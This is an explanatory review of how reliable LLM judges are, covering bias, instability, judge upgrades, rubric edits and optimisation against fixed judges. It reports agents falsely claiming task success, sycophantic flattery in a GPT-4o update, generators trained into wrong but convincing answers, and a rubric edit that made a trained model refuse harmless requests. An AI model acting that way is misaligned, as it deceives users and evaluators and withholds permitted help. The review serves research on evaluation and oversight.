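A judge can also favour models trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge contests between the trained copies.

The leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its contests when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini judges, its average is 50%, and its win rate with GPT-4o is a fifth (20%) above that average. The score is the mean of this excess for the two teachers.

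| Pair of teachers | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

This design deals well with the objection about quality, because both teachers judge the same answers and a better student would do better with both. But the score measures only how much the two judges disagree, so it would be near zero if they had the same bias. All the large scores involve Gemini, so it's hard to tell whether leakage is general or whether Gemini's judgments were unusual. The judges also date from 2024.

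Leakage was strongest in the smallest student models, and it grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues also define two looser relationships, in which the judge and the data generator belong to the same family or one was built from the other. They report that closer relationships produce more leakage. Leakage favors models trained on the output of the judge or of related models. A developer may not notice this, because companies often don't disclose their models' training data.

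### Failed work that looks finished

Judges of agents have to decide whether a task was completed. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on 1,019 runs by computer-use agents, which operate websites, phones and desktop programs as a person would. Three people labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges saw the last five screenshots and a text record of the agent's reasoning and actions at every step.

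The paper also has a hard set of 284 runs, drawn mostly from those on which the human labellers had disagreed. Its figures for five of the judges convert to these error rates:

| Judge | False-pass rate, all runs | False-fail rate, all runs | False-pass rate, hard runs | False-fail rate, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 30.3% | 30.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 19.1% | 35.4% | 52.3% |
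| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7% | 2.5% | 54.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 3.2% | 82.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 0.2% | 98.5% | 1.2% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge overall, at 89.7%. Its accuracy fell to 69.7% on the hard runs, 70% of which had failed, so a judge that rejected every run would have scored about the same.

Most of the judges were lenient. Sun and colleagues report that every judge's most common error was accepting an incomplete task, which accounted for at least 48% of each judge's mistakes and two-thirds of mistakes overall. Wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one across all judges, and by about two to one among the strongest.

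The 48% minimum can't be right for all 27 judges. Claude Haiku 4.5's rates imply that it accepted about 74 failed runs and rejected about 84 successful ones. Even if every run it wrongly accepted was incomplete, these would make up only 47% of its mistakes. The minimum may apply only to the seven judges whose errors the paper breaks down in a chart. So leniency is the usual error, but some judges are too strict.

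Sun and colleagues removed parts of the input to see what the judges relied on. Removing the text record lowered accuracy by 7.2 percentage points and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Removing only the agent's reasoning, while keeping its actions, lowered accuracy by 1.8 points and changed 11.6% of verdicts. Showing different screenshots moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5% to 7% of verdicts. This is no more than random variation, since rerunning the same judge on the same input, with some randomness, changed 6% to 9% of verdicts.

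Judges probably rely on the agent's account because it is the easiest evidence to use. It describes the whole run in the same terms as the task, whereas five screenshots show only the end of a run that may have taken 100 steps. Checking the screen is also difficult, and on the hard set the judges were worst at catching failures caused by the agent misreading it. An agent that misreads the screen may report success in an account that shows no sign of a problem.

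The judges did worse without the record, so it gives them some useful information. The experiment shows that they depend on the text, but not how often a false claim of success alone would change a verdict. Editing only the final claim would test that directly.

Lenient judging most benefits agents that stop early and report success. A skill library that uses a lenient judge to decide what to keep may store procedures from failed runs.

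### Comparisons with clinicians

Researchers also check judges of written answers against experts. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* does this with six Rwandan clinicians and 524 health question-answer pairs, 416 in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda. A district hospital and the Rwanda Biomedical Centre chose the clinicians to represent clinical judgement in the country's frontline healthcare, so the judges are measured against local practice.

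A judge's agreement with experts can depend on the criterion. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compares a judge with two doctors on a sample of 640 answers to questions about eye conditions. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For accuracy, kappa was 0.79 between the judge and a senior ophthalmologist, and 0.66 between the ophthalmologist and a more junior doctor. For completeness, the corresponding values were 0.44 and 0.57. The judge also gave higher completeness scores than the ophthalmologist did, so a loop that used this judge could keep answers that the ophthalmologist would consider incomplete.

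Agreement was much higher in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, where a judge of answers to patients' questions about surgery agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.85) and was neither more lenient nor stricter than they were overall. The judge used the same fixed categories as the physicians, which may have helped, but this study differs from the one on eye conditions in too many other ways to be sure.

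### Different verdicts on different runs

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. The flip rate is the share of runs whose verdict differs from the most common one for that pair. It averaged 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so a minority of pairs caused most of the instability. The least stable pair had a flip rate of 56%, which can exceed 50% because the judge could also declare a tie.

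The chance that two runs disagree is higher than the flip rate. If 14% of verdicts on a pair favor one answer and 86% favor the other, two runs will disagree 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24% of the time.

The 13.6% figure probably overstates the flip rate in most uses. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers and randomised their order between runs, so some of the flips may come from position bias. With the models' randomness set to zero, the flip rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But a loop tends to compare close pairs in its later rounds, where unstable verdicts mean that some candidates win by chance.

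When the same models scored the answers separately on a 10-point scale, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan argues that forcing a choice can turn a negligible difference into an apparent winner. But Landesberg found that direct comparison can also reveal real differences between answers with tied scores. Repeating the comparison helps distinguish negligible differences from real ones, if the order of the answers varies.

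Consistency alone does not show that a judge is fair. Norman and colleagues tested 16 of their 21 judges for repeatability, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between repeated runs. Qwen 3 8B scored highest, at 0.992, but it also had the worst position bias of all 21 judges.

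## What changes when the judge is replaced or its instructions are edited?

A developer who replaces a judge model usually keeps the prompt, the pass mark and the rest of the selection program. If the same candidates then get different scores, the cause is either ordinary noise or the new judge. Zhang and Yang's experiments contradict what they describe as a common assumption among people planning such a replacement, that the newer model will be stricter. They also argue that the average score is the wrong measure to monitor, because an upgrade can reverse the candidates' ranking without changing the average.

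### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang write a judge's score as

s = g(w·z + b)

where z is a list of the judge's assessments of a candidate on separate criteria, w holds the weight of each criterion, b is a fixed offset, and g is an increasing function that turns the weighted sum into a score. An upgrade can change b, w or g, or several of them at once.

In this invented example, a judge scores three research proposals for soundness and novelty. The old judge gives soundness a weight of 0.8 and novelty a weight of 0.2, and adds no offset.

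| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old judge | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 7.6 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Raising b by one point raises every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. If the new judge swaps the two weights, the order changes and A drops from first place to last. If g becomes almost flat, the weighted sums still differ but every score rounds to 7, so the scores no longer separate the candidates. A developer who tracked only the average would see the same one-point rise in the first and third cases, and no change in the second, where the ranking changed.

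Replacing the judge with one that shifts every score by the same amount can cause errors in a loop that compares stored scores with new ones. For example, if A has a stored score of 7.0 and a more lenient new judge gives B 7.4, B replaces A even though both judges rank A higher. If the new judge were stricter, good new candidates would struggle to beat an old winner that keeps its old score. Rescoring the current winner with the new judge prevents both errors, but a fixed pass mark would still need adjusting.

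### Why rescaling can't restore the order

Someone with thousands of old scores might hope to convert them to the new scale instead of paying to rescore everything. Zhang and Yang prove when this can work. If the new weights are the old ones multiplied by a positive number c, the conversion is

new score = g_new(c·(g_old⁻¹(old score) − b_old) + b_new)

This undoes the old judge's scale to recover the weighted sum, then applies the new judge's scale to it.

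If the proportions between the weights change, and the candidates are varied enough, no increasing or decreasing conversion from old scores to new ones exists. A is 2 points sounder than B and 5 points less novel, so it leads B by 0.8×2 − 0.2×5 = 0.6 under the old weights and trails by 3.6 under the new ones. An increasing conversion would keep A ahead of B, but the new judge scores B higher. A decreasing conversion would put C ahead of B, but both judges score B higher than C.

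Suppose another proposal, D, gets 7 for both soundness and novelty. The old judge scores A and D equally at 7.0, but the new one gives A 4.0 and D 7.0. No formula that uses only the old score can separate them, because it has the same input for both. To get the new scores, the developer has to run the new judge on the proposals.

### Three upgrades on the same proposals

Zhang and Yang built their test from 348 proposals based on machine-learning conference submissions from 2022 to 2026. Human reviewers had rated the soundness of each submission and identified its weaknesses. The researchers set aside 48 proposals as anchors (12 clean, 12 flawed and 24 ordinary) and called the other 300 the pool. They froze the proposal text and the exact revision of each judge, so only the judges or noise could cause a change in scores.

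The researchers preregistered the study, fixing the prompts, tests and analysis code for each stage before they saw any of that stage's scores, and logged 17 later amendments. The table gives shifts measured in standard deviations (SD) of the scores, with 95% intervals. Separation is the gap between the average scores of clean and flawed anchors, also in SD.

| Upgrade | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Separation, old to new | Top-30% set changed |
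|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient (0.15 to 0.49) | 0.33 more lenient (0.24 to 0.43) | 1.88 to 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter (0.01 to 0.61) | 0.11 stricter (−0.03 to 0.26) | 1.00 to 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient (0.34 to 0.96) | 0.45 more lenient (0.29 to 0.62) | 0.73 to 0.24 | 59% |

The Qwen result alone refutes the rule that newer judges are always stricter. Zhang and Yang don't claim the opposite rule, and three upgrades are far too few to support it.

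Gemma's average score on the pool shifted only slightly, but individual scores moved a lot in both directions. The new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they had rated highest. Zhang and Yang interpret this reversal as a change in how the judge ranks proposals. The reversal alone doesn't prove that, since a judge that only stretched the old scale would also score weak proposals lower and strong ones higher. But when the researchers fitted the best straight-line conversion to the whole pool, it explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual scores moved.

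Much of Gemma's reordering may have been an improvement. The new version's scores correlated with the reviewers' soundness ratings at 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges in the study. Even a better judge can make old scores unusable, so a developer has to check separately whether the new judge is good and whether its scores are compatible with the old ones.

Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, and 86% of all pairs were tied. The model evidently processed the proposals' content, because its written reasons were specific to each one. When prompted only to list defects, it listed more for flawed anchors than for clean ones, which its predecessor had not done. It failed when converting its assessment into a score. In a selection loop, the tie-breaking rule would then determine most of the winners.

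The collapse also depended on the prompt and the task. Paraphrasing the instructions raised the spread of anchor scores from 0.31 to 0.53 points, still well below the old version's 0.94. On 48 pieces of code, some with deliberate bugs, Mistral-Small 3.2 was 0.79 SD more lenient than its predecessor but still distinguished good code from bad. Testing the upgrade only on code would therefore not have revealed the collapse on proposals.

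### How much of the turnover was noise?

Judge noise alone would change some of the top 30%, so Zhang and Yang had all six judges score the pool a second time. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Upgrade | Tau, old against new | Tau, old version repeated | Tau, new version repeated | Turnover beyond repeat noise |
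|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 12 points |
| Gemma | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 35 points |
| Mistral | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 14 points |

On a second run, 24% of Qwen 3.5's top-30% set changed, as did 29% of Qwen 3.6's. Most of the 37% turnover in the upgrade from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 would therefore have happened without it. For Gemma, the new version accounts for most of the change.

These figures don't match the headline turnover for the Gemma and Mistral upgrades. Adding the excess to the average repeat noise gives totals of about 38% for Qwen, 52% for Gemma and 34% for Mistral, compared with 37%, 39% and 59% in the main results. Mistral has so many ties that its figure may depend heavily on how the program breaks them, but tie-breaking is a less likely explanation for Gemma's mismatch. The 59% in particular is too uncertain to rely on. Both analyses do support the conclusion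 that each upgrade changed the selection more than rerunning the same judge did.

When Mistral-Small 3.2 ran again, it replaced only 2.7% of its own selection. The figure was this low because the program broke ties the same way both times, so it is not good evidence that the judge is stable.

### Giving both versions the same facts

A newer model may score proposals differently because it knows more about the research in them. If so, giving both versions the same information should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang tested this by adding a short list of facts that an unrelated model had extracted from the proposal to what both judges read. As a placebo, they added general statements about the research area that contained no information about the proposal.

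The real facts reduced the gap between the Qwen versions from 0.32 to 0.24 SD, but the placebo reduced it further, to 0.15 SD. For Gemma, the real facts reduced the gap from 0.26 to 0.23 SD, and the placebo reduced it to 0.15 SD. Across the two families, the real facts had an average effect of 0.06 SD, and the data rule out an effect of 0.143 SD or more. Adding a list apparently changed how the judges scored, whatever the list contained, so without the placebo the researchers could easily have credited the facts for the smaller gap.

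The researchers also gave both judges a list of the proposal's defects, based on the human reviews. This seemed to help with Qwen but had no effect in a preregistered repeat with Mistral. When they attached another proposal's defect list to a clean proposal, the old Qwen lowered its score by 0.95 points and the new Qwen by 0.30. An upgrade can therefore change how much authoritative-sounding text affects a judge's scores.

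Zhang and Yang conclude that the versions differ in how they turn evidence into scores, not in their knowledge. The test doesn't fully support this, because the fact lists covered only about 5% of the weaknesses that reviewers had confirmed and the defect lists about 29%, so better evidence might have narrowed the gap. The versions also seem to have detected different things. Another model compared their written reasons for proposals whose scores had moved by at least one point, and found the same substance in only 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. This suggests that z often changed along with w, b and g, though no human checked the model's comparisons.

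### An audit before the switch

Zhang and Yang propose that developers run the old and new judges on a few dozen anchors, about 200 calls in all, before the new judge scores anything important. The audit asks three questions in order:

- Has the judge lost resolution? If more than half of its scores are the same, or if separation between clean and flawed anchors is below 0.30, the developer should not deploy it.
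- Has the order changed? If tau between the versions is lower than each version's tau with its own repeat, the developer should rescore the candidates or keep the old judge.
- Has only the origin moved? If the versions disagree about which side of the pass mark a candidate falls on in more than 10% of cases, the developer should convert the old scores, using the anchors to fit the conversion.

The anchors need to include both good and bad examples. In the researchers' resampling tests, about 24 anchors chosen this way were enough for a working judge. When they drew eight at random, 62% of the draws couldn't be used for the first check. The separation test also caught Mistral's collapse in only 51% of resamples, and Mistral's value of 0.24 was close to the limit. Checking for a single dominant score was much more reliable.

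Converting old scores helped in some cases and hurt in others. In a simulation where a developer rescored only part of the Qwen pool, converting the remaining old scores raised the overlap with the new judge's top 30% from 78% to 83%. For Gemma, every conversion fitted on the anchors predicted the new scores worse than the unconverted old scores did. Gemma 3 had scored all the anchors between 6 and 8, which left little information for fitting a curve.

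Zhang and Yang chose the thresholds after seeing data from the three upgrades, so the thresholds need independent testing. They then froze the thresholds and tried two new pairs of judges. In the first pair, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, separation was still high at 3.11, and the two judges disagreed about whether 12.5% of the anchors passed. The audit therefore recommended conversion. On 220 pool proposals, the shift was larger, at 0.73 SD, and the judges disagreed on 33%, which conversion cut to 19%. In the second pair, DeepSeek's pro model was 0.42 SD more lenient than its flash model on the same anchors, and the audit again recommended conversion.

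This is encouraging, but the researchers applied only the separation and pass-mark thresholds to the new pairs, not the rank test. They reported a tau of 0.85 between single runs of the two GPT versions on the anchors, below the 0.89 and 0.92 that each version reached with its own repeats, so the rank test would have required rescoring. The same is true of Qwen, which Zhang and Yang classify mainly as a moved origin. This matters because conversion can't correct a ranking. On the pool, 27% of the top-30% set changed between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, compared with 18% between two runs of GPT-5.5.

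The anchors also estimated the size of the shift only roughly, overstating it for Gemma and understating it for GPT. The study covers few upgrades and mostly one kind of text. A provider can also alter a model it serves online without changing the version name. Switching to a judge from another family seems even riskier. Across the 12 cross-family pairings, 40% to 77% of the top-30% set changed.

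### Does a newer judge make fewer mistakes?

Yang and colleagues compared judges' accuracy instead of their scores. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model against human labels on four datasets. On the three datasets with pairwise choices, they compared each model with the next size up or the next release, making 18 comparisons in all. After correction for the number of tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters in Qwen3 gave a reliable improvement, and only on two datasets. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%.

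Accuracy changed by no more than 2.2 percentage points from one MiniMax release to the next. Increasing Qwen3's size further had mixed results, and the 32-billion-parameter model was slightly less accurate than the smallest model on PandaLM, another pairwise dataset (76.9% against 77.9%). No judge was best on every dataset, so a developer can't tell from a general ranking which judge will suit a particular task.

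Two judges with similar accuracy can still select different candidates. If each gets 80 of 100 pairs right but they fail on none of the same pairs, they disagree on 40 of the 100. Replacing one judge with the other would change many of the candidates a loop keeps, even though the measured accuracy would stay the same.

Yang and colleagues also warn that the software around a judge can change the result. In their experiment with debates between judges, the program recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a judge's first verdict, and it didn't log how often this happened. Accuracy rose by up to 31.7 percentage points after debate, but without that log, it's impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the debate itself. They recommend storing the raw output, the number of unreadable verdicts and the rule for handling them. Otherwise, a new judge that formats its answers differently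 could look biased when the program is misreading them.

### When the old judge goes stale

Keeping the old judge avoids all these compatibility problems, but has a drawback if the candidates improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, studied small models with extra training in judging. They divided the models that answered questions into an older, weaker group and a newer, stronger one. Their main dataset contained difficult mathematics problems with known answers, and every test pair had a right and a wrong answer from the same model.

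Nine judges trained on the older answers, using three base models and three training methods, were all less accurate on the newer answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of that drop could arise because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot. But that cannot explain why, on the same newer answers, judges trained on newer answers beat those trained on older ones in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The gain was at most 2.0 points for judges that learned only from examples of good judgments, and at least 4.0 for judges that also learned from bad ones.

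The retrained judges remained usable on older answers, with accuracy between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above that of the original judges. Continuing to train an existing judge on newer answers was a reasonable alternative to training a new one, and for two of three base models it did about as well on those answers. Accuracy fell more, by up to 10.2 points, on questions that a judge had not seen in training.

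Singh and colleagues did not follow real judges over time, and their newer models were also stronger, so the results don't separate the effect of a model's age from that of its ability. The results also don't apply directly to a general model that works from a prompt. But they imply that a trained judge in a selection loop becomes less reliable as the loop produces answers better than those the judge was trained on. Retraining creates a new judge, which needs its own compatibility audit.

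### Human ratings as a fixed point

Both the audit and retraining need trusted labels, which often come from people. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested how stable such labels are. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, participants rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. The human-written idea was the same both times, and participants were not warned that it would repeat.

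The average score of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on a 10-point scale, but the 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the study doesn't establish a general shift, despite its title. It does show that individual ratings are unsteady, with a test-retest reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. One person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before anyone could confidently call it a real change of opinion. The importance that people gave to originality, feasibility and the other criteria stayed fairly stable. In the scoring model, this means w held steady and b may have risen a little, with a lot of noise.

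Zhang, Wang and Chen also fitted an LLM judge to the first round of ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second. The new selection appeared better, but the gain disappeared when they subtracted the change in the repeated idea's score. This correction is sound in principle, though it relies on a noisy score for one idea per person. The two selections also shared an average of 2.78 ideas out of six, which would make any real improvement harder to detect. The result is a good reason to doubt the gain, but it doesn't show that the fitted judge was no better.

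A developer who collects fresh human labels to check a new judge needs to include some items that people have rated before. Otherwise, a change in the raters could look like a change in the judge.

### Edited instructions

A developer can also change a judge by editing its instructions while keeping the same model. Weng and colleagues found that swapping a strict safety policy for a lenient one flips many verdicts. Such a change is deliberate and easy to see. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied rubric edits that look like ordinary improvements. They checked each edited rubric against human preferences on a benchmark, as a careful developer would, and then measured its agreement with human preferences in a different domain.

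In the worst case for helpfulness, agreement in the target domain fell from 61.9% to 52.4%, while benchmark agreement rose from 72.8% to 73.2%. In the worst case for harmlessness, target-domain agreement fell from 82.6% to 54.7%, while benchmark agreement also rose. Both people and language models tended to prefer the edited rubrics in blind comparisons, so reading the rubrics would not have revealed the problem.

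These results come from a deliberate search for damaging edits, so they indicate what an attacker could achieve, not what usually happens. With the main judge, Qwen3-14B, rubrics tuned only to do well on the benchmark changed target agreement by between −4.7 and +2.4 percentage points. Accidental drift is therefore possible, but in these tests it was much smaller than the drift from deliberate edits.

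The altered preferences carried over into models trained on the judge's verdicts. In the target domain, those models won only about 40% of comparisons with models trained under the original rubric. They also did worse in the benchmark domain, where the judge had passed its check. A judge can be equally accurate under two rubrics and still make different errors, and training probably amplifies errors that consistently favor the same kind of response. Under one edited rubric, refusing to engage counted as the safest response, and the trained model went on to refuse harmless requests.

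Ding and colleagues tried three common safeguards: giving the judge correctly judged examples, taking a majority vote among three judges, and checking the rubric on a second benchmark. The second benchmark helped most, but it did not reduce the 27.9-point loss in the worst harmlessness case. A benchmark can show that a judge works on material like the benchmark's, but a loop that selects other material needs trusted labels from that material.

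### A changed reward mix in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the rollout. It first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), and later gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

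OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, and the update added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In the scoring model, changing the reward mix means changing the weights, w. Suppose an honest answer scores 9 for accuracy and 5 for user approval, and a flattering one scores 7 and 9. With weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for approval, the honest answer wins by 8.2 to 7.4. With equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 8.0 to 7.0. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI did not publish its weights. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment and listed better use of memory and fresher data among the changes that may have contributed. We therefore can't tell from this case how much the thumbs signal contributed on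 its own.

The checks before release missed the problem. Automated test results were generally good, none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the user trial results and later called that decision wrong. Such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the user trial relied partly on the same kind of feedback that had just gained influence over the model's training.

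## What happens when candidates are optimised against a fixed judge?

A judge can become less reliable even if its model and instructions stay the same, because the candidates can change. A generator that trains on a judge's verdicts, or rewrites its work to satisfy them, produces more of whatever the judge accepts. This includes better work, but also mistakes the judge tends to miss. As those mistakes become more common, the judge's false-pass rate rises.

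### Scores keep rising after quality falls

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth, or "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised answers against one of these smaller models using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

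The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original distributions of answers, so d measures how far optimisation has shifted the distribution. α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the benefit wears off. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly with n.

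The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-4 gains 0.67 standard deviations of gold score and best-of-16 gains 0.99. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 candidates and falls to 1.16 by 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

The earlier model of selection pressure can't produce this fall if its errors are normally distributed and independent of quality. Gao and colleagues make the same argument and conclude that something else must be involved, such as errors with a different distribution or extreme answers on which the reward model no longer tracks quality.

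Larger reward models and more training comparisons both raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model had about the same effect as stopping early.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall. Omitting the reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimisation, and neither did correcting for answer length.

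The other direction concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given number of human or simulated comparisons can support. In their simplified model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about the others. Even someone who knew the best relevant response among those 2M could gain only about as much as the highest of that many normal draws. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise the ceiling.

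Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). The peak gold gain followed √(log M) (R² of 0.992 in the main test), but log M fitted almost as well (0.990). Under either fit, quality improves slowly as comparisons are added. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the theoretical ceiling by a factor of only about 1.4. The theorem limits how much quality can improve but does not itself predict a fall.

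### A rising pass rate with flat accuracy

All these studies use a model's score or preference as the truth. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, instead used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with known answers, and optimised against a prompted LLM judge. The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B by self-play, meaning that one model both wrote and judged the answers. Each round had three steps:

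- The model writes four answers to each of 128 questions. It must return only a final answer and a short account of its working, with its normal thinking mode switched off.
- The same model judges each answer without seeing the correct one.
- Training makes the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

Zhou deliberately restricted the model's reasoning to lower its accuracy and leave room for errors to spread. A program also compared the final answers with the known correct answers. This comparison was a hidden anchor because neither the generator nor the judge saw its results.

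After training, the judge approved 94% of answers to 1,319 test questions, up from 72%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. These figures are averages over three runs.

Because one model had both roles, training might have made the judge more lenient instead of making the answers more persuasive. To check, Zhou took a subset of 128 questions and had the original, untrained judge mark the answers from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before training and 89% of those from after. The wrong answers it accepted from after training were shorter on average and neatly structured, but had arithmetic errors, so a preference for length or padding can't explain the change.

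Zhou ran a control experiment to test whether this kind of training inflates pass rates regardless of the reward, keeping the algorithm and data the same but rewarding answers that matched the known solution. The gap between pass rate and accuracy moved by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 0.03. In the matching run with the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 0.14 and accuracy did not improve, so the judge's reward caused the inflation.

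The effect doesn't appear every time. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B in both roles, the pass rate rose by 0.16 to 0.21 in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed flat in all five. A developer who runs such a loop once and sees no inflation might still see it in another run.

### How large the gap can get

The gap between pass rate and accuracy follows from the two error rates. Let a be the share of answers that are correct, f the false-pass rate and g the false-fail rate. The judge passes a share 1 − g of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so

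pass rate = a·(1 − g) + (1 − a)·f

Subtracting a gives

gap = (1 − a)·f − a·g

The gap is at most 1 − a, the share of answers that are wrong, because f can't exceed 1 and g can't be negative. After training, one of the main runs had a false-pass rate of 0.906 and a false-fail rate of about 0.035. With accuracy at 0.202, the formula gives a gap of 0.72, close to the measured average of 0.735 across three runs.

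Zhou compares the measured gap with this ceiling in several settings:

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Measured gap | False-pass rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-4B, step-by-step reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
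| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

A model that is right 84% of the time can inflate its pass rate by at most 16 points, because only 16% of its answers are wrong. But the judge in the third row still accepted 54% of those wrong answers. A loop that stores individual answers or procedures can therefore keep wrong ones even when the average gap between pass rate and accuracy is small.

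The bound follows from arithmetic, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. If the formula uses current accuracy, no judge can exceed the bound, and if it uses accuracy from before training, a judge can exceed it only if accuracy falls. The more informative result is how close the gap came to the bound, which accuracy alone doesn't determine. On hard competition-style problems, for example, Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 0.637 before any training, which set the bound at 0.363, but the gap was only 0.086.

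The gap can also grow without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them itself, then used hidden unit tests to check which programs worked. Choosing the judge's favourite of the 16 rather than taking a single program widened the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. The gap also depended heavily on the judge's prompt. With a strict prompt, Llama-3.1-8B passed fewer of the selected programs than actually worked (a gap of −0.11), but with a lenient one the gap was +0.72 on the same programs.

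### Other judges accept the same errors

If the generator had only learned the quirks of one judge, an unrelated judge should catch the errors. Zhou tested this by having models not used in the training grade the wrong answers from before and after it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (same model as the generator) | 65% | 91% |
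| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama unanimous | 44% | 55% |

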